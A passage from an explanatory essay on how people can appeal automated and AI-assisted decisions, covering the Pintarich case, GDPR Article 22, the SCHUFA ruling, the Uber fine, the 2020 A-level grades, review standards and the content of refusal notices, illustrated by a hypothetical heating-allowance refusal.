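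Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, doubted that it would stay rare. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. In his view, Celantano was in the same position as an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its official had been thinking, everyone else would be unsure what they could rely on. Kerr also wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

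Read broadly, the majority's test means that if a program refuses a benefit and no official thinks about the claim, there might be no decision to review, because there was no mental process. The majority did not go that far. They were deciding whether the Office had used its power to cancel interest, they got little help from earlier cases about which decisions courts can review, and they accepted that their definition might not suit every issue. Pintarich could also go to court over a later decision that a person had made. The immediate danger is therefore greater for people who rely on a favourable automated letter than for people who want to challenge an automated refusal.

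Huggins (2018) wrote in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the case raises wider questions about whether traditional administrative law doctrines still suit a digital age. Australia's High Court did not take up those questions in this case. Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

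A legislature can remove the difficulty by providing that a program's output counts as the agency's own decision. Kerr pointed to an Australian statute on business names that already does this. Someone misled by an automated letter may also have a claim that does not require a decision, such as a claim that the letter formed a contract. Pintarich tried to add that argument on appeal, along with one based on his reliance on the letter, but all three judges agreed that he had raised them too late.

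### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

In European data protection law, the lack of human involvement has nearly the opposite effect. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers a decision about a person if it is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit has a legal effect. Being refused credit or losing access to paid work can be similarly significant, while seeing one advertisement instead of another usually is not.

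Article 22 forbids such decisions, with three exceptions. A deployer may make one if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. When the deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If no exception applies, the person can complain that the deployer should not have made the decision that way at all. Other countries have adopted similar wording. Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 contains a comparable right, as Nairametrics noted in *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

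The word "decision" does little to narrow Article 22 of the GDPR, according to advice from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024). The word "solely" can narrow it a great deal, because an employee who clicks "approve" on every refusal has taken some part in each one. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the "solely" qualification as a long-standing concern.

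The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and supplies it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person the Court called OQ. When OQ asked about the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took no further action against SCHUFA. OQ then sued the state, and SCHUFA took part only as an intervener.

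SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm came from the lender's independent choice. On that view, OQ would have had no effective recourse, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, had made no decision. The Court rejected the argument, as the National Law Review reported. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the evidence before the Court was that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

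As a result, Article 22 binds the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency's duties also depend on how its customers use the score. If one bank refuses almost everyone with a low score and another treats the score as one consideration among several, the same score could count as a decision about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's.

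The Court did not give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a percentage would not settle the matter. A lender might follow 98% of low scores because its staff never look at anything else, or because they examine each file and nearly always find the score right. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about how the staff work, which the lender has and the applicant does not.

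### The incentive to add a nominal human

A rule that applies only when no human takes part gives deployers a reason to add a minimal human check. Suppose an insurer's software rejects 10,000 claims a month. A clerk who spends 30 seconds approving each rejection needs about 83 hours a month, roughly half of a full-time job. Without the clerk, if 5% of the rejected customers ask for human intervention and each request takes an hour, the insurer needs 500 hours. The clerk's check takes about a sixth of the time and may catch almost no errors, but if the law accepts it, customers lose their right to contest the result under Article 22.

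*OQ v Land Hessen* weakens this incentive when the score comes from another company, because the involvement of the lender's employee no longer exempts the scoring agency from Article 22. A bank that produces its own scores can better argue that the ruling does not cover it, since the case concerned a score passed to a third party. But the Court's reasoning, that the applicant would otherwise lose the protection, seems to apply equally within one organisation.

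Lawmakers can also define the human's role. The UK now treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". California's rules require the person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Either definition should exclude a clerk who spends 30 seconds on a decision, although someone would still have to find out how long the clerk spends.

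Another approach is to grant a right of review whether or not a human was involved in the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, allows workers to seek review of certain decisions that an automated system has "taken or supported". A company therefore can't avoid review of those decisions by adding a clerk to the process. The drawback is that software supports most decisions in a large organisation, so a deployer may have to offer reviews of many decisions that people had already considered properly.

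### Who may bring the appeal

The person subject to a decision is usually the one who appeals it, since they have the most at stake. But many people do not know that they can object. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about their right to human intervention. Others will not think an appeal is worth their time, especially when each person loses a small amount.

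Representative bodies can help with both problems. Under the GDPR, a person can authorise a qualifying non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf, and member states may let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation. An organisation that handles a hundred similar complaints can notice that they share a cause, which no single complainant could see. This matters most when software has applied the same misreading of a rule to everybody. However, the provision on representation covers complaints and court cases, and does not give the organisation its own right to contest a decision with the deployer under Article 22.

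Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform worker can ask the platform to review decisions such as suspending an account or withholding pay. A representative can ask on the worker's behalf where national law or practice allows it. The platform must give a reasoned written answer within two weeks. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so what a worker can demand depends on each country's legislation.

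Sometimes only a representative can appeal. After the government cancelled England's 2020 A-level exams, the main qualifications for university entry, because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual replaced them with calculated grades. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, a statistical model then used the school's past results, adjusted for the pupils' earlier attainment, to estimate how many of each grade the school should get, and assigned them by rank. For small classes, the model gave more weight to the teachers' predictions. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted.

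Only the school, not the pupil, could appeal to the exam board. It could argue that it had submitted the wrong data, that the board had made a mistake in using the data, or that past results were a poor guide to that year's class, for instance because a boys' school had begun to admit girls. It could not argue that a pupil deserved a higher rank. A pupil who thought a teacher had ranked them unfairly had to raise it with the school, which had produced the ranking, although allegations of bias or discrimination could go through a separate complaint.

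Keeping ranks out of the appeals protected other pupils, because with a fixed number of A grades, moving one pupil up could push down a classmate who had no part in the appeal. But it also left pupils unable to challenge the judgment that mattered most to their grade. Just before results day, ministers announced that a mock exam result could also support an appeal. Ofqual published criteria for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. Two days later it abandoned the model's downgrades and let pupils keep their teachers' grades, or the calculated grade where that was higher.

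A decision can also go against someone who complained about another person, as when a user reports a post as illegal and a platform's software leaves it up. The EU's Digital Services Act gives both that user and the post's author access to the platform's internal complaints system. When only the author can appeal, the platform hears about posts it wrongly removed but not about those it wrongly left up, so an operator who adjusts the system in response to appeals will tend to make it more lenient. Benefit agencies face the same imbalance because overpaid claimants seldom appeal.

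### Five laws compared

The table sets out five general laws on automated decisions. They overlap only in part, and not all of them provide an appeal.

| Law and start date | Trigger | Who may use it | What they get | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: since May 2018 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The decision subject; non-profit bodies may bring complaints and court cases for them | A general ban; where a contract or consent permits the decision, human intervention and a right to contest it | Data protection authorities and courts |
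| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: automated-decision rules since February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The decision subject | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest | The data protection regulator and courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: 2 August 2026 on its face, but see below | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | An affected person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | National market surveillance authorities |
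| Colorado SB 26-189: due on 1 January 2027 | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan | A person who receives an adverse outcome | An explanation, correction of wrong personal data, and human review where commercially reasonable | The state attorney general only |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology: compliance from 1 January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | The consumer, including employees and job applicants, or an authorised agent | Notice, information about the decision and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

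Suppose software gives a job application a low ranking, and a recruiter reads the whole file before rejecting the candidate. If the recruiter genuinely considered the application, the rejection probably falls outside Article 22, the UK Act and the Californian rules. Colorado's law could still apply if the ranking materially influenced the recruiter, and so could Article 86, which covers many recruitment systems. If the recruiter merely confirmed the ranking, all five laws could apply.

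The UK Act also changes when a deployer can make a significant decision by machine alone. The GDPR allows this only under one of its exceptions. The UK now mostly requires just that the deployer provide the safeguards, with tighter limits when the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. A British applicant can still contest the result but will less often be able to argue that the deployer should have used a human from the start.

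Under California's rules, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets the person appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Separate exceptions cover some uses in hiring, work allocation and admissions, so some people get neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

SB 26-189, which Colorado's governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so a rejected tenant whose landlord ignores a request for human review can report the landlord but cannot sue under it. The attorney general also writes the rules that implement the law, and those rules will affect how much deployers can refuse under the phrase "commercially reasonable".

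Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision but does not require anyone to reconsider it. It is also unclear when the article starts to apply. The AI Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. An amending law, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, postponed the main duties for the high-risk systems relevant here to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its wording it seems to have applied since August 2026. A deployer could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed, and that Article 86 cannot apply until they do. People who need an explanation sooner may do better to ask for one under the GDPR.

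Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would also make clear that a deployer may decide by machine even when a human could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception easier to use. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own. Until the two agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

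### The Uber drivers

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 came from a collective complaint on behalf of drivers who had lost access to Uber's app. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed it with France's data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The European Data Protection Board, in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, puts the number of drivers at 171. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation with the CNIL's cooperation. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failures to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending drivers' data outside the EU.

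The Dutch authority's third decision on the complaint, announced on 21 August 2026, concerned two Uber practices. Uber temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged possible fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn through the app while Uber blocked their accounts, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000.

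Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reported a weaker claim, that Uber *no longer* permanently deactivates accounts by machine alone, though this may be a loose paraphrase of the same statement. Nairametrics reported that Uber also says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

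Uber also argues that few people were affected, and told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the other practice in the case, temporary fraud suspensions, and covers only one year. The European Data Protection Board dates the events from 2018 to 2022, although Nairametrics and Gore-Langton give 2020 to 2022. The authority has not published its own total, so outsiders cannot yet judge how many drivers lost income.

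The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, not from the number of drivers. PPC Land gives that turnover as about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion here, and Uber's fine was about 1.85% of turnover.

Uber has appealed, and by 8 October 2026 no court had given a final judgment. The appeal concerns the company's conduct and the size of the penalty, not whether any particular driver committed fraud or deserved a low rating. The fine does not restore drivers' accounts or replace their lost earnings. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain data about the decisions, told Reuters that it is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

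## Grounds of appeal and how far the reviewer should defer

Someone with a right to appeal must still identify an error, called a ground of appeal, that entitles them to a different decision. The reviewer then decides how far to trust the original decision, and when the dispute is about what a rule means, that choice often determines who wins.

### One refusal, eight grounds

Suppose an agency pays a weekly heating allowance, except for weeks when the claimant is "absent from home without good reason". Marta breaks her hip in a fall and spends three weeks in hospital. The agency's online form has fields for the dates of any absence and a choice of four reasons: holiday, work, family and other. She enters the dates and picks "other". A language model receives her answers and the rule, and refuses the allowance for all three weeks. The explanation given is that she did not tell the agency before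 she left and that an absence without notice is not for good reason, although the rule does not require notice.

Marta could consider eight grounds, though their names and boundaries vary between legal systems.

| Ground | What she must show | What success changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The decision relied on something untrue, and the truth could alter the result | Her own file |
| Wrong rule | A different rule, or a different version of it, governed her claim | Her file and any others with the same mix-up |
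| Misreading | The rule, properly understood, does not support the refusal | Her file and potentially every file decided on that reading |
| Ignored circumstances | A fact that matters under the rule played no part in the decision | A new decision that considers it, and perhaps a new form |
| Inconsistency | The agency treated a like case better without a good explanation | Usually a fresh decision, because the other case may be the mistake |
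| Discrimination | The rule or system disadvantages a protected group without justification | The practice, for everyone in the group |
| No authority to automate | The law reserves this kind of decision for a person | A human decision, which may be another refusal |
| Unlawful or hopelessly vague rule | The rule conflicts with a higher law or gives no usable standard | The rule itself, for everyone |

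Marta would probably lose an appeal on the ground of wrong facts, because she was away on the dates she gave and "other" was a truthful answer. If the agency had recorded her return two weeks late, a reviewer could have used the hospital's discharge letter to settle the matter in minutes.

Whether the model applied the wrong rule depends on where the notice requirement came from. If the agency had loaded the regulations for several benefits into one system, and the model took the requirement from another benefit's regulations, she could win by comparing the two texts. If the model produced the requirement while interpreting "good reason", she has to argue that it misread the right rule. The model's explanation is consistent with either possibility, so she may have to plead both grounds.

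Her best argument is that the rule was misread. It does not mention notice, and nobody can give advance notice of a fall. The agency could reply that nobody needed heating in an empty flat, but the rule makes an exception for claimants who are away for good reasons, even though any claimant's absence leaves the home empty or with fewer people in it.

She should also succeed on the ground of ignored circumstances, because the form had no place for a hospital stay and the model therefore never received the most important fact. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and lawyers writing on nine other legal systems considered a similar problem, in which an online platform blocks a restaurant owner's application for a €5,000 pandemic bonus without giving reasons. In the Dutch answer, Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink describe a real case from Amsterdam, where a digital form stopped a man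 from completing his application for Covid support because his housing costs were too low. The authority denied that the message on his screen was a decision, but in 2022 a court held that he could challenge it.

Inconsistency is harder to prove. Suppose a neighbour spent the same weeks in hospital and kept her allowance. Marta would need to know what was in the neighbour's file. Even then, the comparison would show only that one of the two results was probably wrong, and the agency could restore consistency by refusing the allowance to both.

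A discrimination claim could reach further. A notice requirement falls hardest on people who are likely to need emergency treatment, including many disabled people. But one refusal does not establish a pattern, so Marta would need figures for other claimants. An American court might also ask whether she had suffered the kind of injury that allows her to sue. In the American answer published with Zußner and Wang's, Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman report a 2021 case in which a man lost a pandemic payment because of a computer error. He accused the federal tax agency of indifference to his disability because it had failed to fix the error. The court held that losing the payment was not a sufficient injury and dismissed the case without considering the merits. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman caution that tax law may partly explain the result.

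In Germany, Marta could argue that the agency had no authority to leave the decision to a machine. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act bars full automation where an agency has discretion or a margin of judgment. According to Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer's German answer, legislators did not trust software to interpret ambiguous terms correctly, and wanted full automation only where the facts lead to a single lawful result. "Good reason" looks like a term they had in mind. The agency could respond that a vague word does not by itself create discretion or a margin of judgment.

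Estonia also forbids AI from making decisions that involve discretion. People who challenged logging permits there in 2022 alleged that AI had made the decisions, but the forestry authority had used other electronic tools that left its staff free to decide. An appellant therefore has to show that software replaced an official's judgment, not just that the agency used it.

A challenge to the rule itself would probably fail. "Good reason" is vague in borderline cases, but it clearly applies in others, and legislatures often use similar phrases. Marta would have a stronger challenge if a statute entitled hospital patients to the allowance and the agency's rule denied it to them.

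### Correcting a fact and contesting a reading

Laws on automated decisions tend to give the clearest rights to people whose data is wrong. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), someone who receives an adverse decision can seek correction of "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data, but this right does not require the deployer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

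If that law covered Marta's claim, she could argue that a record of her absence that omits her hospital stay is materially inaccurate. The GDPR would help her more, since its right to rectification covers completing incomplete data. But neither right would require the agency to withdraw the conclusion that her reason was not good enough.

The limit has a sensible explanation. A discharge date can be checked against a document, but if people had a right to "correct" every score they disliked, lenders and employers would have no scores to use. The drawback is that correction, the simplest remedy, does not cover a misreading, which is the error most likely to recur in other people's files.

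In Colorado, Marta would have to use the separate right to human review, which applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. None of these provisions expressly requires the reviewer to reconsider what the rule means, although a reviewer with the authority to override a decision ought to be able to do so. The attorney general could make this explicit in the rules on human review, which are due by 1 January 2027 according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026).

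The definition of a consequential decision also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a deployer might try to avoid both correction and review by describing its check on absences as fraud prevention.

In principle, people can use other routes to challenge a misreading of a rule. The right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to factual mistakes, though it applies only to solely automated decisions. Appeals against public agencies commonly cover errors of law. A customer of a private insurer can sue on the contract, and the court will then decide what the policy's words mean.

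Courts often reverse the priority that data rights give to facts. American judges reviewing a federal agency generally defer to its findings of fact but decide questions of law themselves. Data rights therefore offer only weak protection against a misread rule. Courts offer much stronger protection, but they are more expensive to use, and few people will go to court over three weeks of heating allowance.

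### Three standards of review

A reviewer who decides afresh asks what the correct decision is. Under this standard, Marta would win if the reviewer thought an emergency admission was a good reason for being away, whatever the model had concluded. In the Netherlands, a person who objects to a tax decision gets this kind of reconsideration from the tax authority before going to court. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* describes it as review "de novo and ex nunc", meaning that the authority decides again based on the current situation. If the same procedure applied to the allowance, Marta could supply the discharge letter during the review and have it taken into account.

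Under a reasonableness standard, the reviewer leaves a decision alone if a sensible decision maker could have made it. The traditional British test is hard to meet, because the decision must be "so unreasonable that no reasonable decision-maker" could have made it. Gordon Anthony, in the British answer published with Zußner and Wang's, thinks the restaurant owner would meet that test because the platform rejected her for an entirely arbitrary reason. Marta's case is less clear, because a reasonable official might well expect notice of a holiday, and the agency would say that the model had extended a sound principle a little too far. British judges normally decide for themselves what a statute means, so Marta would prefer to present the notice requirement as an error of law.

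A reviewer limited to procedure looks only at how the agency reached its decision. The reviewer might check that the agency notified Marta, gave reasons and let her respond. The agency did give a reason, so she could lose under this standard even though the reason was bad.

Reviewers can still overturn a decision for procedural failures. De Bellis compared how eleven legal systems would treat a tax demand and penalty for alleged fraud when the only explanation was that an algorithm had flagged the taxpayer. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain would annul the decision for lack of reasons. In Germany and Estonia, the main weakness would be the lack of evidence.

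France and Germany treat procedural defects very differently. Since July 2020, a French administrative decision that relies on an algorithm has been void if it omits the required statement saying so. In Germany, an agency that gave no reasons can supply them later, even during the court case. The court then grants the benefit if the applicant qualifies, and otherwise lets the refusal stand despite the defect. The French approach gives agencies a strong incentive to disclose their algorithms, but a claimant who wins on that ground may receive a second refusal that includes the missing statement.

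### Austria and Italy

Austrian administrative courts decide appeals afresh. In their analysis of Austrian law, Zußner and Wang treat the blocked bonus application as a formal refusal that the restaurant owner can appeal. The court examines the reasons for the refusal, investigates further if necessary, makes its own findings of fact and decides whether she should have received the money. It does this whether hand-written rules or machine learning produced the refusal. The constitution guarantees the right of appeal, so an ordinary statute cannot remove it.

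This method suits Marta because the judge could decide her claim from a discharge letter and an argument about two words, without having to understand the model.

Italian courts also examine the system. In 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that the rule inside an algorithm has legal value even when it is written as mathematics. The rule must therefore satisfy principles such as reasonableness and proportionality, and courts can review it in full. The judge checks how the agency built the system, entered the data, validated the results and managed the process, and whether the rule itself is logical and reasonable.

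A regional court in Naples developed this approach in 2022. It recognised that a judge may be the first human to assess something that software has already decided. It also wanted judges to examine how the designers chose and combined the parameters, because officials exercise their discretion through those choices when they automate a decision. In 2024 a regional court in Rome found a tariff formula incomplete because it reflected only part of the regulations it was supposed to apply. Marta could make the same complaint about a form that leaves out hospital stays.

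The Italian method works best on hand-written code. In another 2019 judgment, the Council of State required agencies to explain a technical formula in terms of the legal rule behind it. When the system is a language model, a judge can read the agency's instructions and the text of the benefit rule, but in Marta's case neither contains the notice requirement. Stefano D'Ancona, who wrote the Italian answer, says that Italian courts appear to have found a solution only for rule-based systems. He considers the opacity of machine learning an unresolved problem that is more technological than legal.

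An Austrian court can correct Marta's result without finding out why the system failed, whereas an Italian court is better placed to find a design fault that also affects other claimants, provided someone can explain the design.

### *Loper Bright* and the best reading

For forty years, American federal courts often deferred to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If not, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency that administered the statute, even if the judges would have read it differently.

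The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Fishing businesses had challenged a rule that could require them to pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. The statute made certain other fishing operators bear such costs but did not address Atlantic herring boats. One appeals court found the statute not wholly clear and deferred to the agency. Another also ruled for the agency but did not say which of *Chevron*'s two steps it relied on.

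Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an ambiguous statute still has a single best meaning, which courts must find for themselves. The government argued that courts should defer to agencies partly because agencies know their subject. Roberts answered that courts are the experts in interpreting statutes, though they can still learn from an agency's experience. An agency's view carries more weight when it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The government also argued that deference keeps federal law uniform, but Roberts saw little value in a uniform reading that is wrong.

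If a federal statute contained Marta's rule, a judge following *Loper Bright* would ask for the best reading of "good reason". The agency's one promising reply would be that the phrase gives it discretion. Roberts accepted that Congress sometimes delegates discretion to agencies, including through flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then fixes the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. But the agency would still have to show that it had exercised the discretion itself, and Marta could point out that nobody there had thought about hospital patients.

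The decision interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. It does not require state courts to review state benefit decisions in the same way, and it does not help someone disputing a private insurer's decision.

### The latitude of a human examiner

Courts have long allowed examiners more freedom than they allow most officials. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and software grade legal answers, describes the German rules for examinations that control entry to a profession. Judges fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong. They defer more on how persuasive or well structured the answer was, checking only whether the examiner read the script completely and correctly, applied the same standards to every candidate, and avoided contradictions and improper considerations.

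The candidate also has latitude, so an examiner must not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if the examiner prefers another. The candidate may still get fewer points for arguing it weakly. The examiner also must not penalise the same error twice when an early mistake makes later steps look wrong.

Ambiguity can favour different people, depending on the legal rule. *Chevron* let the agency choose among the permissible readings, *Loper Bright* requires the court to find the best one, and German examination law protects a candidate who has chosen any defensible solution. A grader working from a rubric with one model answer could easily violate that protection by marking a different defensible solution wrong. Nagl found no study that tested an automated grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives or on errors that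 follow from an earlier step.

Human examiners are also given latitude because they accept certain duties. They must read each script personally and form an independent view. If a candidate raises substantiated objections, only those examiners can reconsider the grade, and they must do so. If a university simply adopted a model's grades, no examiner would have made the original judgment, so none could reconsider it. Nagl concludes that, when academic credit is at stake, current evidence supports using automated graders to assist examiners but not to replace them.

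### Does a machine's reading deserve deference?

The first argument for deference is that people are inconsistent. Nagl cites a study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 German law scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. An agency that fixes the version and settings of its software can at least treat identical files more alike. Deciding every case afresh on review could bring the variation back, and reviewers may not have time to do it if the system makes hundreds of thousands of decisions.

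Some lawyers also think language models are good at finding the ordinary meaning of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the proponents' argument that a model can approximate the reading most people would give, leave judges less room to pick a convenient dictionary, and do this cheaply. Judge Kevin Newsom made a similar point in the trampoline case about the wide range of writing that developers train models on.

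Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea. They took 138 invented insurance disputes that 1,338 Americans had judged in an earlier study, and gave each to 14 openly available models and GPT-4. In one dispute, a driver's policy covers accessories in his car, and the question is whether a damaged GPS unit is an accessory. The researchers worded each question in nine ways. Some versions made trivial changes, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage.

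Small changes in format sometimes produced very different conclusions, and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. The models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But an agency that wants deference should have to show that its own system is consistent when applying its own rules, because whoever words the question may be able to influence the answer.

Caputo (2026) proposes conditional deference in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. An agency would document its system's purpose, data, performance, failures and changes, and have an independent party confirm that it had met auditing standards. Courts would then presume that the technical parts of its decisions were reasonable. An appellant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed. Because one audit can support many decisions, the work of oversight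 need not grow as fast as the number of decisions.

Caputo prefers audits to explanations partly because an agency can give a plausible explanation of an output without knowing what produced it. Marta has this problem with the notice requirement, because if she proves that no such requirement exists, the agency might run her claim again and get another refusal with a different reason.

An audit is good evidence that software extracts dates correctly, but much weaker evidence that it applies the right reading of a disputed rule. Suppose auditors test the allowance system on 1,000 old claims, of which five involve emergency admissions. If the system wrongly refuses those five and gets the rest right, it scores 99.5%. If the auditors also take the notice requirement to be part of the rule, they will count the five refusals as correct and the system will score 100%.

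The model also lacks the authority that might justify deference to an agency. A legislature can give an agency power to decide what counts as a good reason, and voters can hold someone responsible for how the agency uses that power, but nobody has given it to the model. An update can even change the model's interpretation of a rule without anyone amending the rule. Caputo thinks an agency should have to give notice and explain the expected impact of an update that materially affects outcomes or reasoning, since the update may have changed the rule in practice.

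A reviewer can reasonably give some weight to an interpretation that officials adopted, explained and published before the software applied it. Officials did not do this for the interpretation of "good reason" that the model applied in Marta's file, so the reviewer should decide the question afresh. The agency can still keep its decisions consistent, because once an appeal body has decided that an emergency admission is a good reason, the agency can add that interpretation to the model's instructions and test whether the model follows it.

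## What an appellant needs to know and prove

The agency's explanation mentioned the notice requirement, which is the only reason Marta can argue that the model misread the heating allowance rule. If the agency had refused her without giving a reason, she would have had to guess whether it doubted her dates, objected to the answer "other", or had confused her with someone else.

### A bad notice and a good one

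Suppose Marta had received only this:

> We have refused your heating allowance following an automated assessment of your personal details, absence information and application history.

This could be entirely accurate and still give her nothing to challenge. The rule is about absences, so she can hardly object that the agency considered "absence information". She needs to know what the agency thought the information showed and why that counted against her. A usable notice might look like this:

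> We have refused your heating allowance for 2 to 22 March 2026. Regulation 14, in the version in force since 1 January 2026, excludes weeks when a claimant is "absent from home without good reason". We treat an absence as having a good reason only if the claimant told us about it before leaving. You entered the dates of your absence and gave the reason as "other". We refused the claim because we have no record of a message from you before 2 March. Software made the decision (model version 4.1, instructions dated 12 February 2026), and no official considered it.

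With the rule and its version, Marta can look up the text and find that it does not mention notice. She also knows which reading of the rule the agency adopted, so she can challenge it. She can see from the list of facts that the hospital stay is missing, and because the refusal notice identifies the step that decided the case, she does not need to prove her dates. The system and prompt version matter more to the reviewer, who can use them to find other refusals that the same instructions produced.

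Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, made a similar point about job applications in a comment on Colorado's draft rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant who is told only that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion. The comment, filed in October 2026, is a proposal, and Colorado may require less.

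### Starting a review and winning it

A good notice helps Marta find an error, but she may also need evidence of it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a trigger standard, the evidence needed to start a review, from an overturn standard, the larger amount needed to reverse the decision. A trigger standard might, for example, require enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error. How much evidence each standard requires depends on the law and the institution.

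If the agency reopens a refusal whenever a claimant gives it some reason to doubt the decision, a photograph of Marta's hospital wristband should be enough to reopen hers. Before paying her for all three weeks, the agency could reasonably ask for a discharge letter with the dates.

Some appeals do not require the appellant to show anything before a review begins. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, lets people ask for human intervention without first producing evidence. Where an appellant does have to show something first, someone with no access to the system must be able to meet the requirement, because often only a reviewer can obtain the evidence that would settle the case.

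### Explanation and evidence

An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did, and evidence is what someone can use to check whether that account is true and the decision correct. Teachers in Houston had a fair amount of explanation but very little evidence.

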